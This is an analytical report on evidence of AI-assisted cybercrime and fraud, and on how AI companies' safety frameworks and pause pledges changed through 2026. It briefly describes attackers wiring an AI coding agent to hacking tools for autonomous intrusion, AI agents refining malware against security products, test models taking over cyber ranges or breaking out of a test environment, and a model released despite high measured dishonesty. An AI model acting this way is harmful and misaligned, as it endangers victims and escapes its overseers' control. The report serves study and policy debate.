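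Break-ins through software flaws rose from 20% of the total to 31% in a year. Flaws also accounted for 32% of the entry techniques in Anthropic's data. Verizon found this concerning but did not say how many of the real break-ins involved AI. Some coverage did give a figure, including ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), whose headline attributed 31% of recent breaches to AI-assisted attacks. In Verizon's report, that 31% includes every break-in that began with a software flaw, with or without AI.

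Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) similarly reports that attackers were carrying out familiar operations faster, and that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack was "limited rather than absent". It draws on the security firm's investigations and its monitoring of more than 625,000 customers. Its main example is an attacker who ran about a dozen AI agents on a device inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malicious code, tested it against security products from Sophos and a competitor, and used the results to improve the next version. They produced nearly 80 modules in days, which would have taken a human developer weeks. The attacker then stole data and deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

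The agents recorded almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos found that the evidence did not fully support that record. Criminals also disagree about AI's value. On the forums Sophos monitors, some were recruiting prompt writers, while others dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work.

The sceptics' case rests mainly on these findings. Attackers still have to get in, move around and take data out, and defenders already know how to look for each step. Verizon concluded that organisations do not need to reinvent their defences but do need to keep up with faster attacks. It warned that this assessment might be out of date by the time it was published.

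A familiar attack can do more damage if attackers can repeat it more often. Sophos cites a campaign in which an attacker using commercial AI tools compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries within five weeks. Speed and low cost raise the number of attempts, even when the techniques are not new.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. It connected the agent to freely available hacking tools and built software around it so that the agent could scan a target, break in, move through the network and collect data. The agent decided what to do as it went. According to Guru and colleagues, the group compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

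The campaign scored 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, although it used only 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Unlike in those accounts, the AI did most of the work of linking the techniques together. Sophos puts the automated share at 80–90% and calls the campaign the closest thing to autonomous operation on public record, but considers it an anomaly rather than part of a trend.

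Three months after the disclosure, the International AI Safety Report said that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", according to TechInformed. Sceptics often repeat this statement. The report explained that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people because the systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

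By December 2026, that explanation was out of date for the best models, since GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's Zero Energy network in all twelve of its runs. The statement itself is well supported until the middle of 2026 but uncertain after that. Sophos, with evidence up to about June, wrote that fully autonomous campaigns "remain unconfirmed at scale", which is weaker than saying none had been reported. The NCSC's November report on the rise in AI-driven attacks described familiar methods and cheap tools. Several companies' models did break into real systems during tests in 2026, but no attacker had directed them to do so.

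Full autonomy may be the wrong threshold. If people do only 10–20% of the work, a team limited mainly by staff time could run five to ten campaigns in the time one used to take. Automating the rest would save less labour than GTG-1002 had already saved.

### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most useful official figures on fraud. In 2025, the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, largely because most of the money was lost in fake investments.

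The FBI did not track AI-related complaints before 2025, so no earlier figure exists for comparison. But it has three years of figures for the types of crime in which AI could help most, including business email compromise, where a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

| Losses in $ millions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | AI-related, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,570 | 6,571 | 8,649 | 632 |
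| Business email compromise | 2,947 | 2,770 | 3,047 | 30 |
| Fake technical support | 925 | 1,465 | 2,135 | 19 |
| Romance and similar scams | 653 | 672 | 929 | 19 |
| Posing as government officials | 394 | 406 | 798 | 7 |
| Employment fraud | 70 | 264 | 363 | 13 |
| All reported crime | 12,500 | 16,600 | 20,877 | 893 |

Losses to people posing as government officials nearly doubled in 2025, rising by $392 million. Cloned voices and fluent AI-written messages could have contributed, but victims mentioned AI in cases worth only $7 million. Business email compromise is another obvious use for AI, yet losses from it were only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023.

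Total reported losses also did not grow faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. Older people, often described as the main targets of AI scams, reported 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses. These figures show no sign that AI has changed how fast internet crime losses grow or who loses the most money.

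Such comparisons depend on victims knowing that AI was involved, and many do not, because a good cloned voice sounds real to them. The FBI draws the same conclusion, noting the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in investment losses overall.

The label can also be applied too broadly. FBI notes define it as describing the medium or tool used in a crime, but the annual report counts complaints "reporting AI-related information", which might include scams that merely advertise AI. Sophos investigated one such scam, in which a British victim lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to a fake investment platform supposedly powered by AI. A network of people ran the scam, apparently from scripts. A victim of such a scam might well mention AI in a complaint even if the criminals had not used any.

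Many victims of fraud never report it to anyone. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion for reported scams and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year, over 30 times as much. The estimates may be higher partly because they cover more places or more kinds of fraud. But if reported losses are a small fraction of the total, a change in people's willingness to report could easily hide a change in the amount of fraud.

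The FBI's figures also understate losses from attacks on companies. Reported ransomware losses in 2025 came to only $32 million, because the FBI normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. According to jcmunera, a single ransomware attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused £1.9 billion in damage. The FBI recorded zero losses from the 16 AI-related ransomware complaints it received, but that is weak evidence of how much damage attackers like the one Sophos caught have done.

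### Violence

Known cases of people using AI to prepare violent attacks are few, and most come from criminal investigations. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. That June, federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had looked up explosives with an AI chat program. It is not clear that AI made the difference in either case, since the attacker might have found the same information with a search engine.

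Crime figures add little evidence. The FBI received 4,826 internet complaints about threats of violence in 2025, up from 1,360 in 2024. Only 95 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI does not explain how AI was involved. The complaints also cover threats rather than attacks. So few attacks are known that one more or one fewer would change the apparent trend. The worst scenarios, such as an attack with an engineered virus, might also happen only once, so their absence from the record is weak evidence that the risk has stayed the same.

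### Counting AI incidents

The most quoted figures for the growth of AI harm come from the AI Incident Database, an open collection that began in 2020. It had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI. Before 2022, the annual number had never reached 100.

Anyone can submit a case to the database if an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for it to qualify. Most cases come from journalists and academics, so the database overrepresents events that were prominent or covered by English-language media. The editors also keep adding cases from earlier years, so the growth rate depends on when it is calculated.

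The incidents vary widely. Stanford HAI's examples for 2025 include antisemitic posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI; fake websites that copied a bankrupt American fabric retailer; and a wave of romance scams using deepfake videos (realistic fakes made with AI) of the Chinese actor Jin Dong. The romance scams had many victims, while the Grok posts involved no criminal. The FBI alone received about 62 AI-related complaints in 2025 for every incident in the database, which suggests that the database is a much better record of news coverage than of harm.

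The number of incidents recorded depends heavily on how they are collected. A second collection, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automatically searches news in many languages. Its six-month average was 326 incidents a month in January 2026, nearly as many as the first collection's human editors had recorded in all of 2025. Both collections show a sharp rise, but both rely on the news, so more media interest in AI would raise both counts.

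More users would raise them too, even if AI had become no more dangerous to use. The number of incidents on record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = users × incidents per user × share of incidents recorded

Good figures for the number of AI users are hard to find, but Verizon offers a rough substitute. jcmunera reports its finding that the share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Recorded incidents rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. If the total number of users also tripled and editors recorded the same share of incidents each year, incidents per user fell by almost half (1.55 / 3 = 0.52).

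The answer changes if the assumptions do:

| Growth in users | Share of incidents recorded | Incidents per user |
|---|---|---|
| × 3 | Unchanged | × 0.52 |
| × 3 | Halved | × 1.04 |
| × 3 | Doubled | × 0.26 |
| × 1.55 | Unchanged | × 1.00 |
| × 1.2 | Unchanged | × 1.29 |

The first row is probably too optimistic. Employees with work devices are not typical of AI users, and many may have already used AI at home. On the other hand, someone who lets an AI agent work for hours uses far more AI than someone who asks a chatbot one question, so incidents per hour of use may have fallen faster than incidents per user.

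Total harm matters more than the rate per user when comparing threats with defences, because someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam is no better off if millions of others use AI safely. A falling rate would be good news about the products, but it would not mean that the total had shrunk. The rate helps to explain why the total is rising.

Stanford HAI also reports a survey that asked organisations directly about their AI incidents instead of relying on news coverage. The share that had at least one incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may therefore have become more common at the same small group of organisations, though better record-keeping there could also explain the rise.

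### The interests of those who count

Most of the evidence on AI-assisted hacking comes from companies that benefit commercially from publishing it. When Anthropic reports that it has caught spies, for example, it also advertises the power of its models and the vigilance of its staff. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the market research firm Forrester, says of such disclosures, "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." But it argues that security teams are wrong to dismiss them, because only the companies that run the models can see this kind of misuse. Both points are fair. A company's interest in publicity affects which cases it publishes and how it describes them more than whether the cases are real.

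Some figures are hard for readers to check. News Times' *AI related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026) quotes the security firm CrowdStrike as saying that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. That growth rate depends heavily on which attackers the firm counts as AI-enabled. If it includes every group that has ever used a chatbot, attacks that involved no AI could account for much of the rise.

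Early reports can also mistake research for crime. In August 2025, the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first ransomware powered by AI. According to Sophos, PromptLock was most likely an academic demonstration that nobody had used against a victim.

Sophos and Verizon have a commercial reason to reassure customers as well as to alarm them, because a firm whose products detect familiar techniques benefits if customers believe that attackers still use those techniques. Their agreement therefore supports the sceptics less than agreement between two disinterested observers would. However, Verizon published its method for judging how rare a technique is, so others can repeat the assessment.

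Much misuse of AI goes unrecorded. Sophos could prove that AI agents had developed the ransomware attacker's tools only because the attacker left the whole system on a device that Sophos could examine. Investigators usually find a program and cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security firm can show. Anthropic sees only the attackers it catches using Claude. It cannot see anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and the NCSC later found attackers using such models.

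These biases do not cancel out. Publicity makes a few striking cases seem more important than they are, while many ordinary ones go unrecorded because people do not recognize or report them. The record therefore probably makes AI-assisted crime look more exotic and less common than it is.

### Recorded harm and test scores

The available growth rates can be put on the same scale by converting each into the doubling time it would imply if it continued.

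| Measure | Change in a year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking time horizon since late 2024 (AISI) | × 5.9 | 4.7 months |
| Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", 2025 (CrowdStrike) | × 1.89 | 13 months |
| AI Incident Database, 2025 | × 1.55 | 19 months |
| All losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | × 1.26 | 36 months |
| Organisations with an AI incident, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | × 1.00 | None |

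Every measure of recorded harm grew much more slowly than the test scores. Anthropic's risk figures grew fastest, rising from 33% to 56% in six months, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. That rate cannot last, because the share would pass 100% within another seven months.

The comparison supports the sceptics less than it first seems to, because AI-related harm is still a small part of the totals. If AI-related losses reported to the FBI had grown as fast as the time horizon, by a factor of 5.9, they would have risen by about $740 million in 2025, from about $150 million in 2024. That would have been only 17% of the $4.3 billion increase in total losses in 2025. Someone looking at the totals would have seen nothing unusual, since they had risen by almost as much ($4.1 billion) in 2024.

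Most of the figures also stop at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's stop in March 2026, before the models that did well on AISI's cyber ranges appeared. We can't infer from a slow response in 2025 how attackers responded to the models of 2026. The NCSC's report of a marked rise since September is more recent, but it covers only one country over a few months.

The sceptics are right that recorded harm grew more slowly than test scores through 2025, and that most recorded attacks used familiar methods. The data cannot show whether AI-assisted harm also grew slowly. The FBI's 2026 figures will provide the second year of data for its AI category. If AI-related losses grow by about 26% in 2026, as all other losses did in 2025, they will reach about $1.1 billion. If they grow as fast as the time horizon, they will reach about $5.3 billion. Greater awareness of AI scams would increase complaints in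 either case, so a low figure would be easier to interpret than a high one.

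## What companies promised and how the promises changed

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the industry's first joint safety promises at the White House. Their eight voluntary commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased models from theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. None of the commitments required a company to stop training or releasing a model.

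At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the first joint promise not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below levels they considered intolerable. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define those levels. Two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its July 2026 index.

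### How a safety framework works

A framework links a danger level to a test, a required protection and a decision. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI chose these levels with severe harm in mind, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

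Before a release, OpenAI's staff run a set of mostly automated tests and write up the results. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical danger level. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. The committee reviews a second report on how well the safeguards work and recommends what to do. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the committee, but the board can reverse it.

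Every step leaves room for judgment. No test score automatically makes a model High, because the committee also weighs other evidence. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no number for what is sufficient. Timing is another weakness. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing the model only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

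Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a stricter rule for doubtful cases. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a danger level, it would treat the model as having reached that level. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. The rule matters more once models pass every available test.

xAI chose one of the few thresholds with a number. In August 2025, it published a framework in which it promised to release only models with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Later that month, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose dishonesty rate was about 72% by xAI's own measurement. xAI explained that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. That may be a sensible reason to worry less about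 this model, but xAI had made no such exception in its promise. The number at least let outsiders see that the model was over the limit. Reviewers for the July 2026 index found that xAI still had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and called it a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. By May 2025, the policy was at version 2.2, and its main set of protections, called ASL-3, covered both misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready.

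The pledge was weaker from the start than it sounded. It required a pause only when security against theft was inadequate, so training could continue while protections against misuse were unfinished. Anthropic could also use interim measures, and it expected that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". In a footnote, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger level without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

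Anthropic had already loosened some details of its commitments. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

The larger change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved its most demanding protections into the second group and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

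It kept a promise to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak protections, which is when a company would be most tempted to skimp on safety. Both also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger a delay for that reason alone, although Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on such models.

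Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This makes a pause more likely than under version 3.0, but an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

In return for the weaker promise, Anthropic said it would publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals. It also promised an outside review whenever a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks than under the old policy, but have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the risks are high.

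### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI added an exception for rivals' releases ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Its first framework, from December 2023, limited both the release and development of models according to their risk, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises. OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI kept the rule that it would halt development of Critical models, but added that it might require weaker safeguards for its own models if a rival released an equally dangerous one without comparable protection.

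| | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (May 2025) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (February 2026, on its industry-wide recommendations) |
| OpenAI | Only models rated "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" (December 2023) | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" (April 2025, if a rival releases a dangerous model without them) |

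OpenAI can use its exception only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Even so, the least careful company with a dangerous model could set the standard, with OpenAI only slightly above it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated from its own. One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining frameworks "across the board". The dates do not fully support that, because OpenAI's exception came first and Anthropic's footnote about rivals was older than version 3.0. The companies seem to have responded to the same competitive pressure, although Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety, so its retreat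 probably made it easier for others to follow.

OpenAI's framework faced its first serious test in August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed development, as the framework required. This is the clearest public case of a framework changing what a company did.

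Within two weeks, however, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The rewrite did not itself break a promise, since OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. By 11 September, it had launched GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as Critical for cyber-security. The old framework allowed such a launch if the safeguards were good enough. But OpenAI defined "good enough" only once it had a model waiting, when a strict definition would have been expensive.

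### The case for not stopping alone

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on every developer, it argued, so if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

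The strength of the argument depends on the kind of harm. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. If a rival offers the same ability with weaker safeguards, the careful company's pause does little to stop the attack.

Accidents are different, because each company's models add a risk of their own. Suppose three companies each have a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one such accident is

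1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

If one company stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0%. This removes roughly a third of the risk, provided the other two do not speed up or become more careless in response. The reduction is smaller if the company that stops was the most careful. With risks of 1%, 3% and 3%, the total falls only from about 6.9% to 5.9% when the 1% company stops. So the claim that stopping alone helps no one is fairly convincing for misuse but too strong for accidents.

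Critics mostly object to the combined effect of conditional promises. If every leading company promises to be careful only while its rivals are, one careless rival releases all the others from their promises, and no company ever has to stop first. The Future of Life Institute concluded that such conditions encourage "a collective race to the bottom". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi described a loss of trust and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

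In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI is more sympathetic, arguing that honesty about a company's constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding comparable disclosure, and notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI is right that an empty promise protects nobody, but a public promise also helps employees, journalists and customers hold a company to account, and the old wording did that better than the new.

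### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to score the companies as a whole. For the July 2026 edition, the institute sorted evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, and the five companies that answered the institute's survey. The institute could not check most of what the companies said about themselves.

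Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters into numbers, with an A worth 4.0, a C worth 2.0 and an F worth 0. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It set no fixed weights for the indicators, so reviewers could give very different weight to the same evidence, such as a weakened pause pledge.

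| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |

The top companies' scores changed too little to mean anything. If five reviewers grade a domain and one lowers a company's grade by one step, such as from a C+ to a C, the company's domain score falls by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. That would account for Anthropic's entire change. The panel also changed, as two of its eight reviewers left and one new reviewer joined.

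The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss. xAI's score fell by 0.52, equivalent to every reviewer lowering its grade by nearly two steps in every domain. Some of that may reflect secrecy, because xAI did not return the survey this time, for the first time since the index began. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, even though the leaders' scores barely changed.

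The institute is not a neutral publisher. It has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios points out that several of its reviewers share those concerns. A company's score depends partly on whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and on whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral objects that the approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls.

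A bias of this kind affects the level of the grades much more than how they change over time. If the reviewers were too strict, they were probably about as strict in winter as in summer. The index is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic deserves a C+ rather than a B+, and better evidence that the leading companies did not improve much by the reviewers' standards in half a year.

Whether a flat score means the gap is growing depends on what reviewers expect. If they expect the same precautions every time, a flat score means companies took roughly the same precautions with much more capable models, and the gap grew. If they expect more as models become more dangerous, a flat score means companies improved about as fast as expectations rose. The institute told reviewers to grade against absolute standards. But a plan that was adequate for 2025 models may be inadequate for 2026 models, and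 a reviewer who takes that into account has raised the standard. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

### Whether companies kept their word

In August 2025, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored what all 16 signatories had disclosed against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Their average there was 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

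A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. Some companies may guard their models well without disclosing how, since describing a security system in detail can help thieves. The study is therefore better evidence of how many companies gave outsiders any way to check their promises than of how many broke them. The researchers also judged every company by the same pledges, although building the most capable models is not the main business of some signatories, such as the chip maker Nvidia and the software company Adobe.

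AI companies have become less transparent since then. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. It fell partly because the researchers added questions about where companies get training data and how people use their models, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Scores varied widely, with xAI receiving 14 points and IBM 95. IBM's high score suggests that companies that disclose little are largely choosing to do so.

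These results fit the pattern in the pause pledges only loosely, because the amount a company discloses about a model doesn't show how safe the model is. But people outside the companies need disclosure to check every other promise, and the companies were only slightly more open on average in 2025 than in 2023.

### Signs of progress

Frameworks have become more common and more detailed. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 index had one, and all five had recently published or updated theirs. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta added detail on how it identifies risks, and its score went up.

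OpenAI has also gone beyond its 2025 framework in some respects. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. That would move the safety check earlier, from release to training. OpenAI calls the full version, a rigorous argument like those used in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a commitment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described the first phase of a programme that brings assessors from four outside organisations into the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and what the assessors may publish. If the programme works, it could address the most persistent complaint about frameworks,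 that companies assess their own safety.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had also each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that these statements came with many conditions. Well-funded companies in several countries, including China, would all have to stop at once on terms that others could verify. Nobody promised to stop first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

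The calls grew more specific in the autumn. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting in September. OpenAI did briefly pause some of its own training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month. He opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

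These proposals are consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its pledge, because a company that thinks it cannot stop alone should want rules that stop everyone. But companies risk little by making such proposals while agreement remains unlikely. The institute's reviewers also found that the lobbying of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not match their leaders' public statements about safety. Support for a specific bill that included the power to halt training would be much better evidence of sincerity than support for a pause under conditions that are unlikely to be met.

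### Whether law makes up for weaker promises

Governments have meanwhile made parts of the voluntary system legally binding. Three American states now have laws aimed at the largest developers of advanced models. The European Union (EU) has the AI Act and a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with it.

| Law | In force | Main additions to voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|
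| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of the most serious risks; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

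The laws are stronger than promises in some ways. A company can no longer quietly stop publishing its framework or keep a serious incident secret. California also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. xAI could once release a model above its own threshold and face only criticism, but a similar breach today could lead to a penalty in California.

But the state laws leave the most important choices to the companies. California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets danger levels and what protections it applies, but doesn't specify what either should be. The developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law had been in force for almost two months, Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

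Companies have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address California's law and the EU code, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In the new document, OpenAI applies its risk procedures to released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Separate documents are practical because legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from the companies' own, but they also mean that a pause pledge may be in a document that regulators cannot enforce. If every published promise became binding, companies would have a reason to promise less. Keeping two documents reduces that pressure but leaves the more ambitious one voluntary.

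Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market if the model poses a serious risk. None of the three state laws gives a regulator a comparable power. The EU's power is less useful against dangers that arise before release, such as a model at an American company breaking out of its test environment during training.

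The most forceful intervention so far came through export controls rather than an AI safety law. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used these controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Later restrictions also covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So the US government can stop a model when it wants to, whatever the company has promised. But export controls contain no published danger level or required test, so companies and the public cannot tell in advance which model the government will stop or what protection would be enough to release it.

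## How much is spent on safety and how much would be enough

No leading AI company publishes its total spending on safety. Outsiders must estimate it from headcounts, promises of computing power, grants and government budgets. These figures each cover only part of the effort and often come from different years.

### Staff and computing power

The survey used for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Alibaba Cloud divides the work between a team attached to its Qwen models and the company's security team, so its safety headcount depends heavily on how much of the security team is counted. None of the 37 indicators behind the grades measures money or computing power.

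Stephen McAleese, who tracks the AI safety field on the forum LessWrong, estimated that it had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of roughly 40% a year. He added up staff from a list of organisations, so the estimate misses anyone whose employer is not on the list. It may also miss company engineers who spend only part of their time on safety, such as those who work on filters half the week.

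Safety researchers also need computing power to run experiments on large models. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to the promised share.

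Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of its total. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 20% / 3³, or about 0.7%, of what OpenAI had three years later.

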